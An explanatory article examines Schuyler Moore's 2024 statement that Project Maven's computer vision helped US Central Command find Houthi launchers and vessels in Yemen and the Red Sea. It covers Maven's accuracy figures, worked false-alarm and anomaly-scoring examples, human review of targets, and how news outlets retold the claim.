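# Schuyler Moore on the use of AI to find Houthi launchers and vessels in 2024

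## What Moore said, and the campaign it was about

In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg News that artificial intelligence had helped American forces find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. CENTCOM runs US military operations in the Middle East. *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, published on February 26, drew on an interview with her and dealt mainly with air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with one sentence on Yemen and the Red Sea. At the time the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, were attacking merchant ships and warships, and the United States was bombing the launchers and boats they used.

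Moore was Central Command's first chief technology officer. It hired her on October 4, 2022, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Chief Technology Officer* (2022). According to Edwards (2024), in *CENTCOM CTO Schuyler Moore Stepping Down*, she had been chief strategy officer of Task Force 59, a Navy unit in the region that tries out uncrewed vessels and AI, and she left Central Command in late 2024 to become an intelligence officer with the Navy's Sixth Fleet. Her job was to get new technology into use, so she knew the tools well but also had some reason to present them favorably.

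### The Houthi campaign

The Houthi movement began in northern Yemen in 2004, seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014 and fought a Saudi-led coalition until an uneasy truce in 2022. Iran supplies and advises the movement. The Houthi arsenal includes ballistic and cruise missiles, rockets, and aerial, surface and underwater drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Houthi Attacks in the Red Sea* (2024).

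After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and Israel went to war in Gaza, the Houthis began firing at Israel and, from November, at ships. They hijacked the *Galaxy Leader* on November 19, according to *A Red Sea hall of mirrors* (2025) by ACLED, a group that keeps a database of armed conflicts. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then commander of the Navy's Fifth Fleet, counted 25 attacks by January 4, 2024. In the latest, the Houthis used an explosive drone boat for the first time in this campaign, but it hit nothing, according to Military Times' *Houthis have attacked ships in the Red Sea 25 times since November* (2024). By the day of Moore's interview, the Congressional Research Service put the number of attacks on commercial and naval vessels at more than 50. Many shipping firms were sending their vessels around Africa instead.

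The United States and Britain first bombed Yemen on January 11 (already January 12 in Sana'a), and again on January 22, February 3 and February 24. Between these joint raids, US forces struck individual missiles and boats that they judged ready for launch. Central Command called both kinds of strike Operation Poseidon Archer, according to USIP's *Houthi Explainer*. ACLED found that the operation's early phase consisted mostly of "dynamic targeting", which meant hitting mobile launchers moments before they fired. A launcher on a truck can stay under cover for weeks and then be in the open for only minutes, so a command trying to hit one would want help with searching.

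Moore's interview appeared a little over six weeks after American bombing in Yemen began, so her remark cannot cover most of the fighting. In January 2025 Cooper, by then deputy commander of Central Command, said that over the previous 15 months the Houthis had attacked merchant ships 140 times and US Navy warships 170 times, and that US forces had shot down 480 Houthi drones (Defense One, *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat*, 2025). ACLED counted 774 airstrike events in Yemen from January 12, 2024 to May 6, 2025, when Oman brokered a truce between the Houthis and the United States. Of those, 461 came in the last 51 days, under President Trump's Operation Rough Rider.

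### Computer vision and Maven

Computer vision is software that picks objects out of pictures. Developers train it on a large set of images in which people have marked objects of interest, such as trucks or boats, and the software adjusts its internal settings until it can mark similar objects in new images. (The interview article's phrase about algorithms that "can teach themselves to identify objects" describes this loosely.) For each object it detects, the software gives a location in the picture and a type of object, usually with a confidence score. A detection does not establish who owns a truck or whether the tube on its back holds a missile.

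Project Maven is the Pentagon program that brought this software into American military intelligence. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work launched it in April 2017. According to Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* (2017), its first task was to analyze drone video, which the military was collecting faster than analysts could watch. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Col. Drew Cukor*. Special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and unplugged it, and Google, an early contractor, declined to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes two later changes that matter more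 for Yemen. Maven began training models on satellite photographs in 2020, and in 2022 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to pass Ukraine "points of interest", meaning locations that might be worth striking, including 267 in one day.

The Maven Smart System is often called "Maven" too, but it is a separate software platform, built mainly by Palantir, that puts detections on a map along with other information. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a detection appears on the screen in a yellow box, and a user checks it, compares the aircraft or weapons within reach, and can order a strike from the same display. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. When Cooper praised Maven in January 2025 as a "single pane of glass" that his command used daily, he seems to have meant this fused display. Moore's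 interview is about the algorithms, and the article doesn't mention Palantir or the Smart System. She wasn't talking about chatbots either, since Palantir only announced its partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude, the language model later used in the system, to classified networks in November 2024.

### The wording of the interview

The article quotes Moore only briefly, and none of the quotations mention Yemen, the Red Sea or any particular strike. The closest is a general statement that "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." She also spoke of having "more opportunities to target in the last 60 to 90 days", a period that reaches back to December 2023 or the end of November. She said the US was looking for "an awful lot" of rocket launchers, but only those three words are hers. The rest of the sentence is the reporter's, and it describes the launchers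 as belonging to hostile forces in the region, which includes Iraq and Syria as well as Yemen.

Moore's claim about Yemen and the Red Sea exists only as paraphrase. According to Bloomberg News, Moore said that AI systems had also "helped identify rocket launchers in Yemen and surface vessels in the Red Sea", but the report gives no date or number for this. It mentions the Houthis only in the next sentence, as background. The launchers and vessels were presumably theirs, since those were the ones US forces were hunting there. The same kind of software may not have found both. "AI systems" is a broader term than computer vision, and at a Pentagon briefing in December 2022 Moore had described AI that looks for odd behavior among ships (CENTCOM, *U.S. Central Command Chief Technology Officer Schuyler Moore and Innovation Oasis Winner*, 2022).

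None of this is a reason to think the paraphrase is wrong, since reporters usually paraphrase accurately, but no independent source confirms it. The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*, dated the same day, has almost the same sentence because it is a reprint, and its headline goes further than the text.

The sentence then continues, "several of which Central Command, or Centcom, said it has destroyed", in strikes during February. Moore is the source for AI's role in finding the targets, and Central Command is the source for their destruction. Nobody in the article says that a US weapon hit a particular launcher that an algorithm had flagged. The reporter may have had grounds for connecting the two claims, or may have assumed some overlap because AI had helped find launchers and boats and Central Command had announced the destruction of launchers and boats.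 There probably was some overlap. If computer vision was regularly used in the search, it would be odd if it had never helped find any of the targets that US forces went on to strike. But the article leaves the reader to infer this.

Moore gave no date for the use of AI in Yemen, but she was reportedly more specific about Iraq and Syria. In a report that is also a paraphrase, she said algorithms "helped to narrow down targets" there for more than 85 air strikes on February 2, the American response to an attack in Jordan that killed three US service members. CENTCOM (2024) had announced more than 85 targets, not 85 strikes. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that Central Command said in 2026 it could not tell whether one strike of that night was among those Moore meant.

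### Central Command's strike announcements

The missing link would most likely appear in the notices Central Command published about what it had hit. There is nothing about AI, algorithms, computer vision or Maven in its notice on Iraq and Syria, or in a sample of eleven notices from 2024 on strikes against the Houthis.

Most of the eleven follow a formula. On February 1, according to CENTCOM (2024), US forces identified an explosive uncrewed surface vessel (USV) heading for the shipping lane, "determined it presented an imminent threat" to merchant and Navy ships, and destroyed it in self-defense. CENTCOM (2024) used nearly the same words for two more boats on February 5, CENTCOM (2024) for two boats and five missiles struck on February 9, and CENTCOM (2024) for two boats and three missiles the next day. CENTCOM's *Feb. 21 Red Sea Rollup* (2024), its *Red Sea Update* (2024) for February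 22, and its *Feb. 26 Red Sea Update* (2024), which covers the day the interview appeared, follow the same formula. Together, these seven notices list ten boats, nineteen mobile missiles, one mobile launcher for ballistic missiles, and several aerial drones. The kinds of object therefore fit what Moore is supposed to have said, if "rocket launchers" is read loosely. Central Command mostly wrote of "mobile" anti-ship cruise missiles, which presumably means missiles on the vehicles that fire them.

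The other four notices depart from the formula. CENTCOM's *April 1 Red Sea Update* (2024) uses "a threat", without "imminent", for a boat destroyed on April 1. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces, Allies Conduct Joint Strikes on Houthi Targets on Yemen* (2024), on the first joint raid, and *U.S. Forces, Allies Conduct Joint Strikes in Yemen* (2024), on the raid of February 24, give the purpose as degrading what the Houthis can do, and many of the targets are fixed sites such as weapons stores. In the notice of December 21, CENTCOM (2024) likewise describes "deliberate strikes" on a missile store and a command post in Sana'a, meant to disrupt and degrade.

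The absence of AI from the notices is only weak evidence that it wasn't used. None of them names the satellite, drone or radar that found a target, so there was no natural place to mention an algorithm. Central Command wrote them to justify strikes, and US officials were basing their legal case on self-defense under the United Nations Charter, which is why the word "imminent" mattered so much. Still, nobody can count the boats and missiles listed in the notices as AI finds.

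### The limits and the timeline Moore gave

Somebody has to judge what a missile is, whose it is and what its crew is about to do before calling it "prepared to launch", and Moore did not claim that the software did this. She stressed, according to Bloomberg News, that Maven's AI helped to find possible targets, and that the military did not use it to verify them or to fire weapons at them. People checked the AI's output at every step, she said. Analysts and lawyers establish what an object is and whether US forces may attack it, a process the military calls target development, after a possible target is found and before anyone fires. Moore had taken a similar position at a briefing in December 2022, when a reporter asked whether AI had a part in decisions to strike. She answered that it "informs the decision making" by helping to filter down the contacts, and that there was always a human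 decision as well.

The software had since moved further into real operations. Moore said that US forces in the Middle East had spent about a year trying out the algorithms in exercises, on satellite images and other data. This fits her description of exercises at the briefing as sprints of trying a technology, spending 90 days improving it, and then trying it again. After the Hamas attack, the forces began using the algorithms in earnest. "October 7th everything changed," she said, and she called the move to Maven "a pretty seamless shift".

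On that timeline, the algorithms were in operational use about three months before the first American bombs fell on Yemen, though she did not say when anyone first used them there. Her command's region had also had Maven before. Kraus mentions at least eight Maven sites in Afghanistan in 2018, when Central Command was responsible for the country. The shift she described was presumably only from practicing with the newer tools to depending on them.

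Central Command had less success with an AI recommendation engine, which it tested in exercises late in 2023, when the object-finding algorithms were already in use in live operations. The software proposes which target to attack first and with what weapon. Moore said such systems "frequently fell short" of people at both jobs.

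## Finding rocket launchers in Yemen

Missile launchers in Yemen are trucks or can pass for them, and anyone searching for one has far more images than time to examine them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the US military and took over most of Maven in 2023. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, a public conversation from late 2024, he said that his staff look for objects filling about 0.00002 percent of the view, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise. Taken literally, that is a ten-meter truck in an image about 12 kilometers across.

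### From an image to an approved target

Mark Munsell, an NGA official, said in the Bloomberg podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024) that Maven worked with radar and infrared as well as ordinary photographs. That would have mattered in Yemen, where US forces often struck after dark. On February 7, for example, they hit two cruise missiles at 9 p.m. and a third at 11:30 p.m., according to CENTCOM (2024).

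If an algorithm detects something like a launcher and the detection seems worth pursuing, it becomes a point of interest. At a Washington event on September 13, 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore described what happens next. Her example was a point of interest that might be a threat because it was "shooting into the Red Sea", so she was almost certainly thinking of the Houthis. This is a slightly odd example for computer vision, because radar and infrared sensors can detect a launch without software that recognizes trucks. The software should be more useful for finding a launcher that hasn't fired yet, or for finding it again after its crew has moved it.

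A point of interest contains fairly little information. Kraus reports that those the Army's 18th Airborne Corps sent to Ukraine often gave a rough location, an elevation and a time. Target development comes next, and Moore said it takes "a number of very complex processes and approvals". Whitworth uses the term "distinction" for the judgment of whether an object belongs to an enemy or a civilian, and his analysts tell the commander how confident they are in that judgment. Whitworth said AI contributes earlier, in what he called target discovery.

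Then somebody nominates the target, and more organizations, often in other countries, examine the same information before a commander approves it. Central Command used to do this mostly with PDFs, emails and phone calls. Its staff tried out software that put the information in one place during a series of 90-day exercises called Digital Falcon Oasis. They also ran the software alongside the old process during real strikes until the users were ready to switch. As an example of success, Moore cited a targeting specialist who said that passing data from one network to another used to take four hours and 50 people, and now took one click.

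This is workflow software. It passes a file to the next person and records who changed what, but it does not look for launchers in pictures. Central Command has released few numbers, and Mike Foster, then its chief data officer, credited workflow automation and shared data for one of them. In *Applications for Decision Advantage*, a set of slides dated six days before Moore's interview appeared, Foster (2024) wrote that the command had cut the time for nominating, submitting and approving a dynamic target (in the broad sense of one not selected in advance) "from days to hours". He listed "Computer Vision via Maven" on a different slide and gave no figures for it.

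Foster named the Maven Smart System among the command's main platforms, so it may well have helped save those days. But the number doesn't measure how quickly or how well an algorithm found a launcher.

Hours would also be too slow for a missile that is about to fire. Central Command presumably had a faster procedure for striking such missiles, with the authority to approve strikes already delegated, but it has not described one. In 2026, during the war with Iran, the command said that AI had cut some processes from days and hours to as little as seconds, according to Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who interviewed Moore, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix 2026). The system also included a large language model by then, so the same speed can't be assumed for the strikes of 2024.

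### Rocket launchers and cruise missiles

The podcast includes a few of Moore's words that the written interview left out. After mentioning the extra opportunities to target, she says "We have a lot of examples" of the Houthis "presenting those types of threats," so she did have the Houthis in mind. She does not say in the clip which threats she means or that an algorithm found them. Manson, not Moore, then tells listeners that US forces are "finding" rocket launchers in Yemen and that Maven has become an intrinsic part of deciding what to do about them.

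Central Command's announcements from that month mostly list mobile cruise missiles instead. It reported five on February 9 (one of them for hitting targets on land), three on February 10 north of the port of Al Hudaydah, and two on February 26. The February 21 targets did include a launcher, but Central Command described it as a ballistic missile launcher.

A cruise missile isn't strictly a rocket, because it flies like a small pilotless aircraft, usually on a jet engine. But an algorithm searching from above would have the best chance of recognizing the vehicle that carries the missile, and a reporter or Moore herself could easily call that vehicle a rocket launcher. This inference probably matches her remark to the strikes correctly. However, the Houthis also have ordinary rockets, and Moore may have meant launchers that US forces found but never attacked.

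### How often Maven was right

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are about tanks. Manson published them in a Bloomberg feature on February 29, 2024, a day after they appeared in the podcast. People in the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. Experts told her that Maven's rate could fall as low as 30% when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the software was looking for a new type of object.

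Later accounts give different details. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter's summary of Manson's reporting, refers to "objects" instead of tanks and says the models had trouble in any terrain other than desert, because the training images came mostly from deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, a 2026 review of Manson's book, says models' performance fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people were walking in front of green jungle. This was evidently a different test, since it involved people instead of tanks.

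None of these figures comes from Yemen. On terrain alone, Yemen should have been one of the easier places, because much of it is dry, snow is rare, and Manson notes that a lot of the US military's imagery is from the Middle East. The part about new types of object is more worrying, because Houthi crews had every reason to disguise their launchers, and the developers can't have had nearly as many pictures of those launchers as of tanks.

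It is also unclear whether the 60% is the share of real tanks that the software found or the share of its answers that were right. These can be very different numbers. Kraus writes that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, but a model with that many false alarms could still find nearly every vehicle in the picture.

More recent figures mainly cover speed and volume. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, spoke of millions of detections a day and said that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80% in a year. NGA had also accredited two models, one of them for Maven, under a new scheme for checking their quality. GZERO Media (2026) put the Maven Smart System's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. The models have very likely improved since Manson's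 feature, so the 60% should not be taken as a measure of what Maven can do now, although the gains in speed don't necessarily mean that the models are more accurate.

### An illustrative search

When an object is rare, even an algorithm with a good detection rate can produce mostly wrong detections. Suppose an algorithm searches 10,000 image tiles (small squares cut from larger images), 20 of which contain a launcher. It finds 60% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the tiles without one. The 60% is Manson's figure for tanks, and the other numbers are invented.

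The algorithm then finds 12 launchers and misses 8. It also flags about 100 of the 9,980 tiles without a launcher. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 20}{0.6 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 9{,}980} \approx 0.11$$

or roughly one in nine.

Finding more of the launchers would do little to raise the share of flags that are right. If the algorithm matched the analysts' 84%, about one flag in seven would be right. Cutting false alarms to one tile in a thousand would raise that share to over half.

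The search is still worth running. A person would need almost 28 hours to look at all 10,000 tiles for ten seconds each, but less than four hours to spend two minutes on each of the 112 flagged tiles. A flagged tile is also far more likely to hold a launcher than a random tile, which has a one in 500 chance. But striking the flagged places without checking them would hit the wrong thing eight times out of nine.

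One quick look by a person may not be enough either. If the checker recognizes 84% of the real launchers and wrongly accepts 5% of the false alarms, about ten launchers and five other things get through, so a third of the accepted flags are still wrong. Target development is partly meant to catch those five, by using other intelligence or watching the place for longer. Checking the flags will not find the eight launchers that the algorithm missed.

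### Obvious errors and human checks

Moore was confident that people would notice mistakes. "It tends to be pretty obvious when something is off," she told Bloomberg News. This must be true of some mistakes, such as a box drawn around a rock, which people can reject without special training. Manson told Hendrix that the first Maven algorithms flickered in Somalia, because they judged each frame of video separately, and that they picked up everything.

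Launchers in Yemen are a harder case. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an audience member asked Whitworth about a hypothetical armed group that fired at ships from mobile launchers disguised as civilian vehicles. Whitworth, who had run the search for such targets for Central Command during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, called it one of the hardest things he had ever done. "Mobiles are still that hard," he said. Because a launcher can look like a farm truck, a farm truck can be mistaken for a launcher, and the error won't be obvious to the person checking. A missed launcher is even harder to catch, because there is nothing on the screen to check.

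Moore had sounded much more cautious three months earlier, at an online event that the Middle East Institute's *MEI Defense Leadership Series* (2023) dates to November 28. She called AI one of the "less mature technologies" and said its performance was "still quite up and down", according to Washington Technology's *AI’s military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says* (2023). She said that in a conflict, officials would more often than not put it aside, or use it only in very select contexts where they were sure of the risks. Yet by her later account, US forces had been using Maven in operations since shortly after October 7.

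Perhaps computer vision was one of the select contexts. Moore said in November that AI suited tasks where "our ability to detect when it's done incorrectly is quite high", which is close to saying that errors are obvious. She may also have preferred not to reveal a use that was still secret. Either way, her assurance in February looks more like the reason Central Command felt able to use the software than a measurement of its performance. She had told an industry conference on November 14 that early testing with real users would let officials speak "in quantitative terms" about responsible AI (DefenseScoop, 2023), but Bloomberg News quotes no error rate from her.

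At the CSIS event in September 2024, Moore explained how detection can fail. An enemy changes its habits, starts "covering things in tarps" or switches to other vehicles, while the developers may update the model only twice a year. She gave the unclassified example of an aircraft with tires laid on its wings, which many computer vision models no longer recognize as an aircraft. If the developers take six months to fix that, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. In the illustrative search, tarps that halved the detection rate would leave 14 launchers undetected instead of 8, with the same number of false alarms.

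Moore wanted users to be able to label new images and retrain a model themselves. About 100 applicants had offered tools for this, and Central Command was about to test five of the tools with five groups of users. She thought Maven's models did exceptionally well where analysts were "looking for the same thing consistently". She did not say whether Houthi launchers had stayed the same for long enough for the models to do that well on them.

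Moore's report that a recommendation engine "frequently fell short" of people in late 2023 counts in her favor, since it shows that Central Command compared software with human performance and that she was willing to report a bad result. The engine's recommendations were also harder to check than detections, because an analyst can compare a detection with the image, but somebody has to work through the choice again to judge a proposed order of attack.

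Moore said that people had to check every step involving AI, and there is no good reason to doubt this. The value of a check depends on how long it takes and what else the person knows. In Manson's feature, a targeting officer estimated that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Kraus quotes an officer saying "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm.

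An officer can work faster without being careless, since having all the information on one screen saves time looking for it, and other people may have studied the target already. Still, 45 seconds is not long to notice that a suspected launcher is an ordinary truck, particularly for someone who has just accepted a long run of correct answers. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson argues that promising a human decision is not enough, because the public also needs to know whether the person had enough time and would doubt the machine before doubting themselves. Moore had a similar worry in September 2024. She said that users "must, not should, must" check the outputs at every step, and feared that they would get used to thinking "this runs and I don't have to be involved."

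In Yemen, at least, the time pressure on the people checking targets came from missiles that Central Command said were ready to launch, rather than from the number of targets. Central Command struck seven targets over almost 19 hours on February 9, 2024, and five, counting boats as well as missiles, in an hour on February 10.

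## Finding vessels in the Red Sea

A "surface vessel" can be anything from a skiff to a tanker. Bloomberg News did not report what kind of vessel Moore meant, whether it had a crew, or whether a satellite, a drone or a ship's radar had detected it. The Houthis used both crewed and uncrewed boats, according to The War Zone's *Drone Boat Used In Attempted Red Sea Attack*. Moore could also have meant vessels that nobody intended to bomb, such as those smuggling weapons, which had been her usual example when discussing AI at sea.

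Still, Moore probably meant drone boats. According to the same sentence, Central Command had destroyed several of the launchers and vessels in February, and the boats it announced destroying that month were uncrewed. Its usual term for them was "unmanned surface vessel", which Moore or the reporter could easily have shortened.

### The boats struck in February 2024

The words "in the Red Sea" describe these boats less accurately. Eight of Central Command's notices from February list 16 uncrewed surface boats, and only one was clearly at sea. Central Command placed that boat in the Red Sea on February 1, heading for the shipping lane.

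US forces found the other 15 in what Central Command called "Houthi-controlled areas of Yemen". They hit two each on February 5, 9 and 10. On February 8 they attacked four boats, the largest group, and seven cruise missiles, according to CENTCOM (2024). CENTCOM's *Feb. 14 Summary of Red Sea Activities* (2024) adds one boat, and its *Feb. 17 Summary of Red Sea Activities* (2024) adds another, along with the first underwater drone the command had seen the Houthis use since the attacks began. US forces hit the last three boats on February 26, the day the interview appeared, so Moore was probably not thinking of them.

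A Houthi-controlled area could include a harbor, so some of the 15 boats may have been afloat. But five of the seven notices describe weapons "prepared to launch", which sounds more like boats on a beach or a trailer. The February 26 notice also places the boats in Yemen and an aerial drone "over" the Red Sea, so the distinction was deliberate.

Moore's phrase fits one boat in 16 if taken literally, but it probably shouldn't be. Central Command used "Red Sea" as a name for the whole campaign. It called its notices for February 14 and 17 summaries of "Red Sea Activities," although every target in them was in Yemen. Moore may have been using the name the same way, or she may have meant boats that US forces found at sea and only watched.

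The software's task depended on where the vessel was. Looking for a boat on a beach is much like looking for a launcher on a road, but different from looking for a boat that has already left.

### Searching at sea

A satellite image of a moving boat is soon out of date. An hour later, a boat traveling at an assumed 20 knots (about 37 kilometers an hour) could be anywhere within 20 nautical miles of where it was photographed, an area of more than 1,250 square nautical miles. A launcher can move too, but it mostly has to use roads. At sea, one good picture is therefore of little use unless somebody can connect it to a track, a series of positions over time.

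In November 2024, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, then commander of the Fifth Fleet, told a forum in Saudi Arabia that AI was "foundational" to finding bad actors among thousands of well-intentioned mariners, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Wikoff* (2024). He was speaking about maritime security in general.

The Houthis made the sorting harder by disguising some of their boats. On June 12, 2024, a drone boat hit the bulk carrier *Tutor*, the first to strike a ship in the campaign. Covert Shores' *Houthi's Blowfish* identifies it as a converted fishing skiff of a common local type, five to seven meters long, with mannequins aboard to make it look innocent from a distance. The War Zone's *First Look At Houthi Kamikaze Drone Boat That Struck Cargo Ship* describes a video in which the *Tutor*'s security crew seem perplexed as the boat approaches. One crew member died, and the ship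 sank after further attacks.

This happened almost four months after Moore's interview, but Counter-IED Report's *Houthi USV WBIED attacks targeting merchant ships in the Red Sea, Yemen* estimates that the Houthis had already used the same type of disguised boat against a Saudi tanker in March 2020. They also had a modified patrol boat and a purpose-built attack boat, which should be easier to distinguish from fishing boats.

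In a satellite image with half-meter pixels, a skiff like the one that hit the *Tutor* would be 10 to 14 pixels long, and the mannequins aboard would be specks. A computer vision model could accurately label the hull "fishing boat", but that label would not help anyone identify the skiff as a weapon.

Mistakes are also more serious in a busy sea. Manson told Jon Bateman about an argument that, in a possible war in the western Pacific, the US military might accept algorithms that can detect a ship but can't identify it, once commercial ships have had time to leave the area (Bateman and Manson). That argument doesn't apply to the Red Sea in 2024. Traffic had fallen, but merchant ships and fishing boats were still there, and American forces had come partly to protect them.

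### Computer vision and anomaly detection

Central Command has publicly described two ways of using AI to find vessels. At a Pentagon briefing in December 2022, Moore said that Task Force 59, her former unit, had worked on both (CENTCOM).

A camera on an uncrewed boat photographs a vessel, and a computer vision model labels it as a fishing vessel, a commercial vessel or a warship. The method is the same as for launchers, with different training images.

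Anomaly detection starts from behavior. The software takes a large number of past tracks, built from radar or from the positions that larger ships broadcast by radio, and estimates how common each pattern of place, speed and heading is. Central Command hasn't published its method, but a standard way to score a new track $x$ is

$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the estimated probability of seeing a track like it in normal traffic. Suppose one track in eight looks like a skiff drifting over a fishing ground at three knots. That skiff scores 3. If only one track in 4,096 looks like a skiff running straight for the shipping lane at 25 knots, that one scores 12, and an analyst who reviews everything above 10 will see it. (All these numbers are invented.)

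The weakness of this method is that an unusual track isn't necessarily hostile. If the analyst sets the cutoff to catch the rarest thousandth of tracks, and 5,000 tracks come in each day, the software will flag about five a day whether or not anyone is planning an attack. Normal traffic can also change. By early 2024, captains who still went through the Red Sea had good reason to sail differently, so a model trained on traffic from 2022 would probably have flagged many merchant ships with cautious captains.

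The two methods work better together. In Moore's example, computer vision identifies a fishing vessel, and a second layer of software flags that it is somewhere "fishing often does not occur". The picture also shows no fishing equipment. These details make it a suspicious vessel that "we might want to take a harder look at" rather than strike.

No source shows which method the remark about the Red Sea referred to. The phrase "AI systems" in the interview article covers both methods, and one of Foster's slides lists "Anomaly Detection for Streaming Tracks" next to computer vision. But Foster didn't specify ships, so the tracks could be of aircraft.

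Computer vision is a better guess than anomaly detection for the kind of AI Moore meant. It is the only kind of object-finding AI she names in her quotes, and the article is mostly about it. The strikes also support this guess, because a boat that hasn't been launched has no track at sea for anomaly detection to examine. If Moore was thinking of boats like the 15 in Yemen, a person or a program had to recognize them in an image.

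Maven's work on boats was fairly new at the time. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that a big effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms to detect boats began in 2023. The algorithms eventually recognized a Chinese destroyer well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson said their accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. On a vessel with a single camera, a drop of ocean spray could interrupt the tracking.

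It's hard to know how much of this applies to the Red Sea. A destroyer is more than 20 times as long as the skiff that hit the *Tutor*, and the problem with spray affects cameras near the water, not satellites. Central Command may also have used models from Task Force 59, which was sorting pictures of vessels in the region before Maven's push on Chinese ships began.

### Moore's remarks in 2022 and 2023

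Cooper, then the Fifth Fleet's commander, set up Task Force 59 in September 2021, and it worked from Bahrain and Aqaba, Jordan's port at the northern end of the Red Sea (U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Launches New Unmanned & AI Systems Integration Event*). Its main job was watching the sea. By 2022, its uncrewed vessels had sailed for more than 10,000 hours, and two had each spent over 100 consecutive days at sea (U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Fifth Fleet Commander Explains the Role of Unmanned, A.I. in Middle East*).

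Moore explained the idea at the December 2022 briefing with an example from the Red Sea. She said a single destroyer on patrol there was like "one cop car patrolling the whole of California". Hundreds of cheap sensors, or thousands if the Navy counted buoys, could collect enough data to show what normal traffic looked like. Software could then pick out a circle with a radius of 10 nautical miles where something threatening seemed to be happening, and the Navy could send the destroyer there. A circle that size still covers about 314 square nautical miles, but a warship can search it.

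Moore was describing a way to catch weapons smugglers, which involves stopping and boarding ships, and she was speaking almost a year before the Houthis began attacking shipping. Part of the program was still only planned. Cooper wanted a fleet of 100 uncrewed vessels, 80 percent of them from partner countries. The program was also still experimental, and when an Iranian warship towed one of the vessels in the summer of 2022, Moore presented the loss of a couple of hundred dollars' worth of cameras as a useful lesson.

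Moore gave her best-known figure about AI at sea in a 2023 interview with Fox News. She said that uncrewed vessels could record "thousands and thousands of hours" of video or images, which an analyst would need hours and hours to go through, and that computer vision could "drop that time down to 45 minutes". Presumably the analyst would look only at the parts where the software had found something.

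This gain is plausible, but the article reports no trial and no count of the vessels that the software missed. Moore introduced it with "You can imagine", and was again discussing illegal weapons shipments, this time around Iran. She called the whole effort "crawl, walk, run": first having a sensor that can take a picture, then identifying what is in it, and finally knowing where a vessel came from, where it is going and whether that is normal. Finding a drone boat among fishing boats would often require the last step. She did not say how far Central Command had got.

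The 2022 and 2023 remarks make Moore's later claim more believable, because people in the region were already working on AI for finding vessels at least a year before the strikes. But the remarks don't show that this AI found any boat that US forces destroyed.

### Shore-based analysis for warships

The Navy also had analysts on land who helped its ships prepare for Houthi attacks, and some reports have described their work as an AI system. The account comes from Cooper's remarks about the destroyer USS *Stockdale* at a San Diego conference in January 2025. The Houthis attacked the ship in November 2024 as it passed through the Bab al-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. Cooper said that in the six to nine hours before the ship went into danger, its sailors used information from a Navy center in San Diego at least three times to adjust their radar and tactics (Defense One).

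Cooper called this "tactical reachback". Ships sent material back within about 48 hours of a fight, and the Navy used it to send them quick updates. The Navy had gone through this loop 55 times in 15 months, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). The updates were meant to help ships detect and shoot down what the Houthis fired at them, which is a different task from searching the sea for boats.

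In his reported remarks, Cooper didn't describe AI as part of the reachback. He praised Maven in the same talk, but as a separate tool. DefenseMirror's *U.S. Navy Deploys New AI-powered System to Detect Houthi Threats* (2025) appears to have combined the two into one new system that links ships to intelligence centers and uses AI to analyze satellite images. The analysts in San Diego may well have had some AI tools, but the headline isn't good evidence that they did.

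DefenseMirror also reports that Sam Tangredi, a specialist in military strategy and technology, warned that ship commanders could come to depend on analysts' recommendations and lose some of their ability to decide for themselves. This may distort what he told Defense One, which quotes him on a different danger: "at the moment that you need it, your high-technology system might fail you." He thought a good captain already knows how to maneuver and what other options there are if a missile doesn't leave its launcher. He was especially worried about fighting through tightly coupled networks, where he expected something to go wrong.

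The two worries are related, because a captain who relies on advice from shore will be worse off when the connection fails. But Tangredi's quoted objection would apply to the *Stockdale* even if nobody in San Diego had used AI, since it doesn't depend on whether the advice comes from an algorithm or a person.

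## How the statement was reported and tested

Bloomberg News wrote that AI had "helped identify" launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. Other outlets that repeated the sentence tended to drop "helped" and link the AI more firmly to air strikes, usually without any new information. Two years later, journalists asked Central Command whether AI had played a part in a particular strike, but that strike was in Iraq.

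### Retellings of the sentence

The National headlined its reprint "US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen", which leaves out Iraq and gives Yemen equal weight with Syria. Moore reportedly linked AI to strikes only in Iraq and Syria, though the headline may well be true.

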